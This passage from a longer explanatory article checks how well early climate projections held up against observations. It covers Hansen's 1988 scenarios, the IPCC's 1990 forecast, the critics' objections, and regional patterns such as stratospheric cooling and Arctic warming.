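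They also tried a harder reference than no change, the straight-line trend of 1880 to 1980. Extended to 2012, that trend gives a temperature far below even the lowest of Hansen's curves. The Earth warmed by about 0.4 °C in the century before 1980, or 0.04 °C per decade, and by about 0.16 °C per decade afterwards. Extending the old trend would therefore have given an error of 0.12 °C per decade, while a projection that was 30 per cent too low had an error of about 0.05 °C per decade. The projection still has skill against the extended trend, with an estimated score of 0.60, compared with 0.70 against no change.

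A reader of Hansen and colleagues' article objected that nobody could prove its projection wrong because it had no margin of error. That criticism of the curves is fair, but the article also made a claim that could be proved wrong. Hansen and colleagues wrote that the warming from carbon dioxide should rise above the noise of natural variability before the end of the century, and that warming in the 1980s was highly probable.

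To define the noise, they measured how much the global temperature had varied over the previous hundred years. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of the swings, was 0.1 °C over ten years and 0.2 °C over the full century. They expected the warming to pass one standard deviation in the 1980s, which would give about 85 per cent confidence in the carbon dioxide theory, and two in the 1990s, which would give about 98 per cent. They said a large volcanic eruption might delay this, but by no more than several years unless multiple eruptions came close together.

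The forecast was right, at least by a rough check. At 0.16 °C per decade, the warming since 1980 passed 0.1 °C in about 1986 and 0.2 °C in about 1993. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo interrupted the rise for a few years, a possibility the paper had noted. The paper compared the warming with temperature variations over the previous century, which was a cautious standard because those variations included swings caused by volcanoes and by carbon dioxide itself, as well as measurement errors.

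The success is only weak evidence about climate sensitivity, though. Hansen and colleagues found that the dates were the same for any sensitivity between 1.4 and 5.6 °C. They had paired each sensitivity with the rate of ocean mixing that best reproduced the past century, so the more sensitive the climate, the more the ocean delayed the warming. Models tuned in this way project similar warming for the next few decades and differ only later.

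### Scores after 2017

The projections that ended in 2000 or 2010 have final scores, unless scientists revise the temperature records. The other scores can still rise or fall, and the Earth has warmed quickly since 2017.

Berkeley Earth's record warmed by 0.165 °C per decade from 1979 to 2014. Spencer (2026), in *Surface Air Temperature Trends, Climate Models vs Observations, 1979-2025*, gives 0.205 °C per decade for the same record up to 2025. Spencer is a well-known sceptic of climate models, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the warming. As a rough check, extending the comparison from 2014 to 2025 would lower the score of a projection with a constant trend of 0.165 from 1 to 0.80, and raise the score of one with a constant trend of 0.205 from 0.76 to 1. Real projections usually steepen over time, so their scores will have changed by different amounts, but the scores of those that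 looked too warm in 2017 have generally improved relative to those that looked too cool.

RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, gives the trends needed to rescore Hansen's 1988 scenarios. NASA's record shows warming of 0.23 °C per decade since 1984, while scenarios A, B and C projected 0.35, 0.29 and 0.15. These trends give rough scores of 0.48, 0.74 and 0.65, compared with 0.38, 0.48 and 0.66 in the 2020 study. Part of the change comes from using a single record and from starting in 1984 instead of 1988.

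Zeke Hausfather compared the IPCC's 2007 projection with observations to 2025 in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, calculating the trend from every starting year between 1970 and 2011. The models behind the projection match the observed warming since 1970 very well, but modellers ran them in about 2004, so most of that match is a hindcast. For trends that start between 2002 and 2004, which are close to a true forecast, the Earth has begun to warm faster than in 95 per cent of the model runs.

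The same models can match or miss the observations depending on the starting year, and the newer models show the opposite pattern to the older ones. The models used in the IPCC's 2021 report warm about 23 per cent too fast from 1970, because some of them have very high climate sensitivities, but they are closer to the observed rate over the last two decades.

The Earth has warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade over the last 15 years. Hausfather thinks natural variability probably explains part of this rate, since a strong La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, lowered temperatures in 2011 and an El Niño raised them in 2024. He expects it to take a few more years to find out how much of the faster warming will last.

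## A disputed case: Hansen's 1988 scenarios and the IPCC's 1990 forecast

People have argued far more about James Hansen's 1988 projections and the IPCC's first, from 1990, than about the other early projections. Both showed more warming than had occurred by 2017, and critics of climate policy have long cited them as evidence that models overestimate warming. The projections were too high mostly because greenhouse gases built up more slowly than the forecasters had assumed, but Hansen's model was probably somewhat too sensitive as well.

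### The model and its three scenarios

In *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies three-dimensional model*, Hansen, Fung and colleagues (1988) replaced the single column of air that Hansen had used in 1981 with a global grid. Each box covered 8 degrees of latitude by 10 of longitude, or about 900 km by 1,100 km near the equator. They fixed the heat carried by ocean currents at present-day values, so the currents couldn't change as the Earth warmed. The model's equilibrium climate sensitivity was 4.2 °C, a little above the IPCC's current likely range.

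The runs date from about 1984, according to Gavin Schmidt in RealClimate (2018). Hansen's team used measured carbon dioxide up to 1981 and extrapolated after that, so different checks of the projection start in 1982, 1984 or 1988.

Hansen and his colleagues ran the model with three scenarios. The table gives their opinion of each scenario and the carbon dioxide levels that Ross McKitrick and the atmospheric scientist John Christy calculated from Hansen's formulas. The measured level in 2017 was 407 ppm.

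| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of forcing | Exponential | Roughly a straight line | Like B until 2000, then almost none |
| Authors' opinion | "must eventually be on the high side of reality" | "perhaps the most plausible of the three" | "more drastic curtailment of emissions than has generally been imagined" |
| Carbon dioxide in 2017 | 410 ppm | 403 ppm | 368 ppm |
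| Emissions of the main chlorofluorocarbons | Grow 3 per cent a year | Growth slows to nothing by 2010 | Fall to nothing by 2000 |
| Invented volcanic eruptions | None | 1995 and 2015 | 1995 and 2015 |

Scenarios A and B have nearly the same carbon dioxide levels. They differ mainly in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and in an allowance Hansen's team added to A for other gases whose growth they could only guess.

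### The Senate testimony

On 23 June 1988, during a heat wave in Washington, Hansen presented these results to a Senate committee (transcript in Hansen 1988, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*). He said that the Earth was almost 0.4 °C warmer in 1987 than the 1950 to 1980 average, and that the probability of that much warming occurring by chance was about 1 per cent, so he was 99 per cent confident that the warming trend was real.

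He was less exact about the cause. He claimed "a high degree of confidence" that the greenhouse effect was responsible, because the warming was about as large as his model gave and had some of the expected patterns. Newspapers merged the two claims, although warming can be real and have another cause, such as a brighter sun. The Press Herald reported that Hansen saw only a 1 per cent chance that he was wrong to blame man-made gases. Schmidt also describes him as 99 per cent sure of the human cause.

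Hansen's claim about the cause of the warming has held up. Schmidt compared measured temperatures with a newer model's runs that included only natural influences. Even after he doubled the model's internal variability, every year after 1985 was more than three standard deviations warmer than the natural runs. This comparison does rely on a model to estimate what the climate would have done without human influence.

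Hansen also told the senators that scenario A was "business as usual", though the paper he published that summer called B the most plausible. His maps of future temperatures used B. His description of A gave critics a reason to judge him by that scenario, and they still do.

Craig (2008) wrote in Columbia University's magazine that the hearing made ordinary Americans familiar with the greenhouse effect. Members of Congress responded within weeks by proposing laws to limit carbon dioxide emissions.

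### How much too warm

Hausfather and colleagues found that scenario B overstated the warming from 1988 to 2017 by about 54 per cent, while its forcing grew 27 per cent faster than the best estimate of the real forcing. Dividing one by the other shows how much of the error belongs to the model:

1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21

The model warmed about 21% too much per unit of forcing, which gives a skill score of 1 − 0.21 = 0.79. Hausfather and colleagues published this score for Scenario B after correcting for forcing.

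By the same calculation, scenario A's published score of 0.38 for warming over time means that it overestimated the warming by 62 per cent, and the IPCC's 1990 projection, which scored 0.63, overestimated it by 37 per cent.

| Projection | Warming ÷ observed | Forcing growth ÷ estimated | Warming per unit of forcing ÷ observed | Score from this sum | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen, scenario A | 1.62 | 1.97 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
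| Hansen, scenario B | 1.54 | 1.27 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.37 | 1.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Hansen used the same model for both scenarios, but by this measure it responded about a fifth too strongly in B and a fifth too weakly in A. Forcing grew about 55 per cent faster in A than in B, but A warmed only 5 per cent more. Because the ocean delays warming, the ratio comes out too low when forcing grows as fast as it did in A. B is therefore the better guide, and it suggests that the model was too sensitive, which fits the model's sensitivity of 4.2 °C. The size of the excess is uncertain because B's corrected score has a range of 0.41 to 0.98.

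Schmidt reached a more flattering result. He compared trends from 1984 to 2017, which were 0.28 °C per decade in B and 0.19 to 0.21 in the observations. He estimated that B's forcing was 20 to 30 per cent too strong, cut the trend by 20 to 30 per cent, and got 0.20 to 0.22, which he called remarkably close. But forcing that is 20 to 30 per cent too strong calls for dividing by 1.2 to 1.3, which gives 0.22 to 0.23. The corrected model is then still about 15 per cent too warm. Schmidt himself suggests that a sensitivity of about 3.6 °C would have fitted better. (He succeeded Hansen as head of the institute that built the model, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his figures are easy to check.)

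### Why scenario C fails the corrected test

Before the correction for forcing, Scenario C looks better than A or B, even though it warmed a third less than the Earth did. After the correction, its score drops from 0.66 to 0.28, and its warming per unit of forcing is far too high.

Scenario C's forcing hardly grew after 2000, so leftover warming from earlier gases inflates its ratio of warming to forcing. The score of 0.28 means this ratio was 72 per cent too high. Because C's warming was 0.66 of the observed amount, its forcing must have grown at only about 38 per cent of the real rate (0.66 ÷ 1.72). This is roughly consistent with Schmidt's finding that C's forcing was about 40 per cent too low by 2012 and was falling further behind.

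C therefore tells us little about the model's sensitivity. Its temperatures were too low because the scenario had too little gas in it.

### The gases that Hansen misjudged

Carbon dioxide was the only important gas that Hansen's team forecast almost correctly. Methane rose much less than they expected. Climate Audit's *Hansen Scenarios A and B* (2008) shows that methane had by then run parallel to scenario C, at a lower concentration. Part of the gap arose because scientists have since lowered their estimates of atmospheric methane in the 1980s. Nitrous oxide also rose less than in scenarios A and B.

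The largest error was in CFCs. Emissions of the two main CFCs fell steeply, but in scenario A they grow by 3 per cent a year, reaching about 2.4 times their 1988 level by 2017. In scenario B, their growth slows in steps, and emissions level off in 2010 at about 40 per cent above the 1988 level.

Growth of 3 per cent a year was a plausible guess at the time. Hansen, Lacis and Prather (1989), in *Greenhouse Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons and Other Trace Gases*, calculated that CFCs accounted for about a quarter of the yearly growth in forcing from human activity. If CFC production had kept growing as it did in the early 1970s, CFCs would have added more forcing each year than carbon dioxide.

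The Montreal Protocol changed the course of CFC emissions. Governments signed the treaty in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which CFCs destroy. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments turned the cut into a ban. Hansen's team had designed the scenarios in about 1983, so they couldn't have known about the treaty. But governments had signed it before the hearing, where Hansen still called a scenario with growing CFC emissions "business as usual".

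Schmidt calculates that the error in CFCs is almost as large as B's entire excess forcing. Without that error, the forcing would have been about right, because B's excess methane and nitrous oxide roughly offset the human influences it left out. Hausfather and colleagues attribute the excess to methane and CFCs together. Either way, B's total was too high because of gases other than carbon dioxide. Hansen and his co-authors (2000) noted that the growth of these other gases had slowed over the previous decade.

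### When policy overtakes a forecast

Hansen's forecast looks wrong only partly because people acted on his warning. The Montreal Protocol prevented much of the forcing projected in scenarios A and B, but governments signed it nine months before he testified, to protect the ozone layer. His testimony did prompt attempts to limit carbon dioxide, but the concentration measured in 2017 was still between those in scenarios A and B.

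The collapse of the Soviet Union, which had nothing to do with climate forecasts, also helped move the world off the path of scenario A, according to Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics.

A reader of the article by McKitrick and Christy objected that this makes such forecasts impossible to disprove. If emissions had stopped growing in 1988 and temperatures had still followed their actual course, Hansen could have claimed that limiting emissions had prevented the warming in scenario A. That would be a serious problem if scientists measured only temperature, but they also measure the gases. If emissions had stopped growing, the gases would have built up more slowly, so Hansen's model, run with the measured amounts, would have shown less warming than the Earth had and failed the test as too insensitive.

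The same difficulty has come up with a newer scenario, RCP8.5, in which human forcing reaches 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. Many researchers treated it as business as usual. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* describes how the scientists who design scenarios for the IPCC's next report dropped emissions that high as implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends in emissions. The US president posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!".

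Some critics say that RCP8.5 was never plausible, with or without policy, because it requires an unrealistic amount of coal. If so, the people who chose it as a baseline are responsible for its failure. But to the extent that policy did lower emissions, the drop is not an argument against the policy. Zeke Hausfather makes this point in The Climate Brink's *How the DOE and EPA used and misused my research*. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, partly because emissions and warming had followed the more optimistic scenarios. Hausfather replied that those scenarios are consistent with countries' current climate policies, so repealing the policies could push emissions back up.

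### The IPCC's forecast of 1990

In its first report, the IPCC predicted that under business as usual the Earth would warm by about 0.3 °C per decade during the next century (range 0.2 to 0.5), making it about 1 °C warmer by 2025 than in 1990. The scenario assumed that people would keep relying heavily on coal, that nobody would control methane from farming, and that only some countries would carry out the Montreal Protocol. For three other scenarios with progressively tighter controls, the IPCC predicted warming of about 0.2, just over 0.1 and about 0.1 °C per decade.

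David Frame and Dáithí Stone checked this forecast in 2012, in *Assessment of the first consensus prediction on climate change*. About halfway through the period from 1990 to 2030, they judged that the forecast seemed accurate so far. They found this remarkable because the IPCC had left out several influences on the climate. They explained that warming from greenhouse gases had largely outweighed those influences over the twenty years.

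Their verdict fits the IPCC's range better than its best estimate of 0.3 °C per decade. Measured warming of roughly 0.2 °C per decade is at the bottom of the range and a third below the best estimate. Hausfather and colleagues, with five more years of data, found the projection 37 per cent too warm, which implies a projected trend of only about 0.25 °C per decade up to 2017. The IPCC's curve presumably rose more slowly at first than its average for the century.

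Forcing in the IPCC's 1990 projection grew 55 per cent too fast, which more than accounts for the excess warming. Per unit of forcing, the projection warmed about 12 per cent less than the Earth. The ocean's delay in warming probably explains part of this difference, as it does in Hansen's scenario A. The IPCC's best estimate of sensitivity in 1990 was also low, at 2.5 °C. Hansen's model erred in the opposite direction, with too high a sensitivity, though both projections came out too warm.

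### The critics' case in 2018

Patrick Michaels had already attacked Hansen's projection in 1998, when he told Congress that it was wrong by 300 per cent and showed a graph from which he had removed scenarios B and C. He could point to Hansen's phrase "business as usual" as a reason for showing only scenario A, but by 1998 the real forcing was closest to scenario C, according to Skeptical Science. Removing scenario B was also indefensible, because Hansen's paper had called it the most plausible of the three.

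Michaels and Maue (2018), in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Thirty Years On, How Well Do Global Warming Predictions Stand Up?*, described all three scenarios and declared that "the winner is Scenario C". They wrote that temperatures had not risen significantly since 2000, apart from the El Niño of 2015–16, and that the Earth was behaving as if people had capped carbon dioxide emissions in 2000. They concluded that governments should adopt more modest forecasts.

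Their argument depends on counting only carbon dioxide, which followed scenario A or B while temperatures rose about as much as in C. On that basis, the model greatly overestimated warming. But the model responds to all the gases together, and their actual total lay between B and C, as did the warming.

EDF (2018), a blog of the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, replied that climate policy doesn't rest on a single forecast from 1988 and pointed out that the think tank where Michaels worked, the Cato Institute, has financial links to the fossil fuel industry. The first point is right but doesn't defend the forecast, and the second doesn't affect whether the numbers are correct.

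Michaels and Maue also wrote that the IPCC's models had predicted about twice the observed warming since satellite measurements began around 1978. A columnist replied in The Guardian that the IPCC's projections of 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2007 were all remarkably accurate. Both claims are exaggerated, because the 1990 projection overstated surface warming by 37 per cent, which is far less than double but too much to call remarkably accurate.

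McKitrick and Christy (2018), in *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later*, made the stronger case. They found that from 1982 to 2017 the warming trend was 0.29 °C per decade in scenario B, against 0.19 in NASA's record. That is 53 per cent too high, almost the same as the 54 per cent that Hausfather and colleagues later found, so the two sides agree about the size of the overshoot but disagree about its cause.

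They argued that comparing temperatures in 2017 alone made the projection look more accurate than it was, because an El Niño had raised the observed temperature and a hypothetical eruption in 2015 had lowered the temperatures in scenarios B and C. This is a fair point, although they put the El Niño's effect at about half a degree, which seems much too high for a yearly average. Forster and colleagues estimate that 2024, another El Niño year, was only 0.15 °C above the level of human-caused warming.

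They also rejected the correction for forcing. They wrote that converting gas concentrations into forcing is part of what a model does, and that Hansen's projected carbon dioxide level was close to the measured one, so nobody should scale his forcing down afterwards. If the error came from methane and CFCs, they argued, those gases must have a very strong influence in the model.

They matter in the real atmosphere too, as the 1989 calculation for CFCs shows. But McKitrick and Christy have found a weakness in the method. Hausfather and colleagues recalculated the model's forcing from published formulas, so if Hansen's formulas had given too much forcing for a given amount of gas, the method would have counted that error in the physics as an error in the scenario. Schmidt considers the differences between ways of calculating forcing small compared with the gap between the scenarios, so this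 weakness probably changes the result only a little.

McKitrick and Christy also wrote, incorrectly, that scenario B leaves out every trace gas except methane and CFCs. Climate Audit had found almost no difference in nitrous oxide between scenarios A and B.

Lastly, they imagined a scenario D, in which greenhouse gases keep rising but have very little effect on the climate after the 1990s. They said it would have matched the observations about as well as scenario C.

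### The same comparisons in 2025

Temperatures since 2017 count strongly against scenario D. RealClimate updated its comparison in January 2026, using the same NASA record and starting year, 1984, that Schmidt used in 2018. The trends are in °C per decade.

| | Trend to 2017 | Compared with observed | Trend to 2025 | Compared with observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.33 | 74 per cent too high | 0.35 | 52 per cent too high |
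| Scenario B | 0.28 | 47 per cent too high | 0.29 | 26 per cent too high |
| Scenario C | 0.16 | 16 per cent too low | 0.15 | 35 per cent too low |
| **NASA's record** | **0.19** | | **0.23** | |

In 2017 scenario C was closest to the observations, as the critics said, but eight years later scenario B is closest. The observed trend has risen from 0.19 to 0.23, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that greenhouse gases have had little effect since the 1990s.

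B's forcing is probably no longer 27 per cent too high. The real forcing has grown faster in recent years, partly because aerosol cooling has weakened, while B's grew in roughly a straight line. Applying the old correction to the new figures would make the model look perfect, since 1.26 ÷ 1.27 is about 1, but a smaller correction would leave it somewhat too sensitive. Some of the recent warming may also be natural. The comparison can continue for a few more years, because RealClimate obtained archived results from the original runs that extend B to 2030 and A to 2060.

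The IPCC predicted about 1 °C of warming between 1990 and 2025. Hausfather puts the warming between 1850–1900 and 1990 at about 0.7 °C, and Forster and colleagues put human-caused warming in 2025 at 1.37 °C, which leaves about 0.67 °C since 1990. Extending NASA's trend of 0.23 °C per decade over 35 years gives 0.8 °C. The forecast was therefore between 25 and 50 per cent too high. If its forcing has kept growing about 55 per cent too fast, its warming per unit of forcing was between 4 and 19 per cent too low. The observed rate is close to the 0.2 °C per decade that the IPCC predicted for its scenario with the mildest controls.

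### The Energy Department's report

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published *Critical Review of Impacts of GHG Emissions on the US Climate*, a report by five authors including McKitrick and Christy. Its section on emission scenarios doesn't mention Hansen's projection or the IPCC's 1990 projection, but it makes the related claim that successive projections of emissions and concentrations since the 1970s have "consistently overestimated observations". The evidence is a graph of carbon dioxide levels from the supplement to the 2020 study by Hausfather and colleagues.

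Hausfather objected in The Climate Brink that the five authors had picked one graph from the supplement and ignored the study's main conclusion, that most old models predicted warming well. He also pointed out that they had wrongly cited the graph as confirming that the IPCC's scenarios of 2000 were too high, when it doesn't show those scenarios. By his account, actual emissions have been near the middle of those scenarios.

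The claim about carbon dioxide is partly right, since Hausfather and colleagues wrote that most of the old projections overestimated it, but "consistently" is too strong. Mitchell's 1970 projection matched the observed growth, and Hansen's scenario B was 4 ppm too low in 2017. Hausfather overgeneralizes in the opposite direction when he says that older models tended to have too little forcing. This is true of several models from the 1970s, whose authors counted only carbon dioxide, but not of Hansen's scenarios A and B or the IPCC's forecast.

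The DOE report also argued that overly sensitive models and extreme scenarios together produce exaggerated projections. In response, the climate modeller Veronika Eyring told Carbon Brief that the IPCC's latest report had already allowed for models with biased sensitivities. Some of the newest models are so sensitive that they make the average warm too fast. As Skeptical Science notes, the IPCC therefore based its 2021 projections on several kinds of evidence instead of the plain average of the models.

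Measurements from several kilometres above the ground give critics more support. Spencer's *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025* compares 39 models with weather balloons, satellites and combined data sets for the tropics, and every model warmed faster than all three kinds of observation. Schmidt conceded in 2021 that satellite trends for the middle of the lower atmosphere were "very much on the low side" of what the models of about 2011 had projected, although the match at the surface was much closer.

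## Checking more than the global average

Most checks of old projections use only the global average, which a model can get right by making two mistakes that cancel. Matching the whole pattern of warming by luck is much harder. For example, a model that is too sensitive to greenhouse gases but also exaggerates the cooling from aerosols may match the observed global average. But people emit most aerosols in the Northern Hemisphere, and the particles fall out of the air within weeks, so the model would show too little warming in the north and too much in the south.

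The pattern of warming can also help identify its cause. A brighter sun and extra carbon dioxide could both warm the surface by half a degree, but a brighter sun would warm the atmosphere from top to bottom, while carbon dioxide warms the lower air and cools the air high above it. But many patterns, such as land warming faster than the sea and the Arctic faster than the tropics, would appear under either cause. Those patterns test whether a model moves heat around the Earth correctly, whatever caused the warming.

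### A cooling stratosphere

Ozone heats the stratosphere by absorbing ultraviolet sunlight, and carbon dioxide cools it by radiating infrared, much of it straight to space. Adding carbon dioxide increases this heat loss, while the ozone absorbs as much sunlight as before. The added carbon dioxide also absorbs more infrared from below, but at its main wavelengths that infrared comes from cold air, so the gain is smaller than the loss. The stratosphere therefore cools until its heat loss matches its heat gain again.

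In 1967, Manabe and Wetherald modelled a single column of air with 150, 300 and 600 ppm of carbon dioxide. Doubling the concentration from 300 ppm warmed the surface and cooled the stratosphere, and halving it did the opposite. The abstract of *Thermal Equilibrium of the Atmosphere with a Given Distribution of Relative Humidity* (1967) mentions only the warming. The stratospheric cooling was a prediction, which a calculation alone couldn't confirm, and nobody then had a long enough record of the stratosphere to test it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' graphic *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021) therefore goes too far in crediting Manabe with having confirmed that carbon dioxide was the cause of the warming, on the grounds that a brighter sun should have warmed the entire atmosphere.

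Weather balloons later showed cooling up to about 25 km. Satellites have measured the layer from 25 to 50 km since 1979, with some gaps before 1986. *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature* (Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues, 2023) reports that this layer cooled by 1 to 2 °C from 1986 to 2022 while the lower atmosphere warmed. The cooling was stronger higher up, as the 1967 model had predicted.

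To test whether chance could explain this, they used a method called fingerprinting. They averaged nine climate models to get the expected change at each latitude and height, then measured how closely the satellite record came to resemble that pattern over time. They did the same with long model runs in which outside influences on the climate stay constant, to see how much resemblance natural fluctuations produce. If the first result is more than three times the second, chance is an unlikely explanation. Including the layer from 25 to 50 km made the ratio five times larger than with the lower layers alone.

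Carbon dioxide caused only part of the 1 to 2 °C of cooling. Ozone loss from CFCs also cooled the stratosphere, though less above 25 km than below. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 temporarily warmed the stratosphere, so some of the cooling early in the record was a return to normal. Two groups at first got very different trends from the satellite data, and their results have only recently come closer. Models on average also overstated the cooling. Even so, the stratosphere did cool, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed it.

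*Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) examined how early the stratospheric cooling could have been noticed if scientists in 1860 had been able to measure temperatures accurately throughout the atmosphere. In the models, human influence on the stratosphere would have stood out from natural variability by about 1885, or by 1894 with measurements from the northern middle latitudes only. At the surface, it didn't stand out until the 1970s. Since models tend to exaggerate the cooling, the real dates for the stratosphere might have been somewhat later.

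### Arrhenius on latitude, season and night

Arrhenius also predicted how warming would vary by season and latitude. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, he calculated that the average warming over the year would be smallest near the equator and largest between 60 and 70°N, with a difference of only about 1 °C. He described the influence as "nearly the same over the whole earth". In an addendum that allowed for the uneven distribution of clouds, he found the largest warming at about 25° from the equator instead.

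Arrhenius's calculations did not show the Arctic warming several times faster than the rest of the world. He did write that melting snow would probably move the largest warming to "the neighbourhood of the poles". He was right about the mechanism and the place, but he didn't calculate the effect.

Arrhenius did worse on the seasons. He found that winters would generally warm more than summers, except between the latitude of greatest warming and the pole. For 50 per cent more carbon dioxide, he predicted that the band from 60 to 70°N would warm by 3.8 °C in summer and 3.3 °C in winter. In fact, the Arctic warms more in winter. *Svalbard winter warming is reaching melting point* (Bradley, 2025) reports that winter temperatures on Svalbard, a group of islands between Norway and the North Pole, are rising nearly twice as fast as the yearly average. At one settlement there, February 2025 averaged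 −3.3 °C, compared with −15 °C for Februaries from 1961 to 2001. A single month's temperature reflects the weather, but the faster winter warming is a long-term trend. Arrhenius did not include sea ice in his calculation. In summer, extra heat in the Arctic melts ice and warms the water, and in the colder months the sea releases that heat to the air through thinner ice and open water.

Arrhenius also expected the Southern Hemisphere to warm less than the Northern because it is cloudier. He put the difference at about 15 per cent in his main text and 9 per cent in the addendum. The Southern Hemisphere has warmed less, by a wider margin than he predicted, but mainly because it has more ocean.

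His last claim was that more carbon dioxide would "of course diminish the difference in temperature between day and night". Such a change could help identify the cause of warming, because a brighter sun should warm days more than nights. The IPCC reported in 2007 that the difference over land had shrunk by about 0.07 °C per decade from 1950 to 2004, but had hardly changed since 1979. If greenhouse gases were the main reason, the difference should have shrunk fastest after 1979, when the gases were building up fastest. Industrial haze, which dims the daytime sun, probably explains much of the earlier change. The difference did shrink, as he predicted, but this is only weak support for his claim.

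### Stronger warming in the Arctic

Manabe and Wetherald's *Effects of Doubling the CO2 Concentration on the Climate* (1975) gave the first full calculation of Arctic warming. Their three-dimensional model covered only part of the globe and had no ocean currents. They attributed the extra warming at high latitudes to the retreat of snow, as Arrhenius had suggested, and to the cold, dense air there, which lies close to the ground and doesn't rise. In the tropics, rising air spreads extra heat through more than 10 km of atmosphere, but near the poles the heat stays in a shallow layer, which warms more.

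Tsakali, Kolbe and colleagues (2025) report in *The time of emergence of Arctic warming, wetting and sea ice melting* that the Arctic has warmed two to four times as fast as the global average in recent decades. The range is wide partly because researchers use different years and define the Arctic's boundary differently.

Modern models agree that the Arctic warms more than the global average, but not on how much more. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, a 2025 review, counts this pattern as a robust success but adds that models may underestimate it in recent decades. Aru, Olonscheck and colleagues (2026), in *Observed fingerprint of global warming exposes model biases in regional climate attribution*, found instead that models warm the Arctic too much.

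Aru and colleagues compared the measured temperature at each place from 1850 to 2022 with the global average from seven climate models, each run many times. Averaging many runs removes most of the random ups and downs, so the average shows the warming caused by outside influences. They treated the part of the local record that rises in step with this average as the forced change and the rest as internal variability. They tested the method on single model runs, where they knew the right answer, and it recovered the forced pattern well for trends over several decades but less well for ten-year trends.

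The method gives each place one fixed ratio of local to global warming for 173 years. If the Arctic has warmed faster relative to the globe since about 1980 than before, a single ratio will average the two periods, and models can show too much Arctic warming over the whole record but too little in recent decades. Natural swings complicate the comparison further. Arctic warming slowed from the late 1990s to the early 2010s, and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New Study Provides Empirical Evidence of Human Influence on Regional Climate Change* (2026) attributes that slowdown to natural variability. The prediction that the Arctic would warm most is secure, but nobody can yet say whether today's models have the right ratio of Arctic to global warming.

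### Land and sea

Arrhenius expected land to warm more than the sea because he thought the sea reflected a little more heat and had more cloud above it. The correction factors in his addendum give a ratio of land to sea warming of about 1.2 in the Northern Hemisphere (1.098 to 0.927).

The modern explanation is instead that land warms more than the ocean because much of it runs short of water to evaporate. Where there is water, part of any extra heat goes into evaporation rather than raising the temperature. Down To Earth's *5 forecasts early climate models got right* compares this to dry pavement heating up more than moist soil on a sunny day. The ocean's slowness to warm adds to the difference, but the difference would remain even after the ocean had fully adjusted.

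Models that Manabe and his colleagues coupled to a full ocean around 1990 warmed more over land than over the ocean. According to the IPCC's 2021 assessment, land was 1.59 °C warmer in 2011–2020 than in 1850–1900 and the ocean surface was 0.88 °C warmer, a ratio of 1.8. Arrhenius correctly predicted that land would warm more, but his ratio was far too small and his explanation was mostly wrong. Aru and colleagues found that current models broadly reproduce the contrast but warm mid-latitude land too little.

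### The ocean model of 1989

One surprising early prediction came from a model that combined an atmosphere with a moving ocean. In *Interhemispheric asymmetry in climate response to a gradual increase of atmospheric CO2*, Stouffer, Manabe and Bryan (1989) gradually raised carbon dioxide in the model. In the Northern Hemisphere, the air warmed more towards the pole, except over the northern North Atlantic. Over the ocean around Antarctica, it warmed very slowly.

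They called the difference between the hemispheres "marked and unexpected". It can't have been a complete surprise, since Bryan, Manabe and Spelman had already reported such a difference in a model with simplified continents, in *Interhemispheric asymmetry in the transient response of a coupled ocean-atmosphere model* (1988).

The ocean around Antarctica warms slowly because strong winds keep pulling up deep water that has not yet warmed, and mixing carries surface heat down. In the model, the overturning current that brings warm water north in the Atlantic weakened as the Earth warmed, so the North Atlantic received less heat.

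The model was crude. It had a coarse grid, a simple scheme for sea ice, and land that held rain like a bucket until the water evaporated or overflowed (Manabe 2017, *Interhemispheric Asymmetry in Global Warming*). It also needed an artificial correction, because models that joined an ocean to an atmosphere tended to drift into an unrealistic climate. Manabe, Stouffer and colleagues (1991, *Transient Responses of a Coupled Ocean-Atmosphere Model to Gradual Changes*) adjusted the heat and water passing between the two by amounts that varied with place and season but stayed the same every year. A constant correction can't produce a trend by itself, but it could affect how the ocean currents respond, which is a fair reason for some doubt about the North Atlantic result.

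Stouffer and Manabe (2017), in *Assessing temperature pattern projections made in 1989*, compared the projected pattern of warming with observations, using the change from 1961–1990 to 1991–2015. As in the model, land had warmed faster than the nearby sea, the far north had warmed most and the Southern Ocean had changed little. Johnston (2017), in *Climate change computer model vindicated 30 years later*, quotes Stouffer and Manabe as finding the similarity "quite surprising". They were judging their own work, but they also reported that warming in the North Atlantic was not as weak in the observations as in the model. They said a longer record was needed to confirm the Southern Ocean result.

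Parts of the Southern Ocean have cooled, rather than warming slowly as predicted in 1989. Modern models don't reproduce the cooling, which Aru and colleagues attribute mainly to natural variability. In parts of that ocean, human influence still can't be distinguished from natural variability in 73 years of data. Slow warming was therefore a good forecast, but some of the match may have come from a natural fluctuation that the model didn't account for. Antarctic sea ice, which grew slightly until about 2015 and then shrank sharply, is consistent with this interpretation.

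In the North Atlantic, the longer record used by Aru and colleagues shows a patch of cooling, so the 1989 model matches observations there better than it appeared to in 2017. But human influence on that patch can't yet be distinguished from natural variability either, and nobody can yet show that a weakening current caused the cooling.

### Heat building up in the ocean

Charney's panel correctly predicted in 1979 that deep water would take up much of the heat. More than a third of the ocean's added heat has gone below 700 metres.

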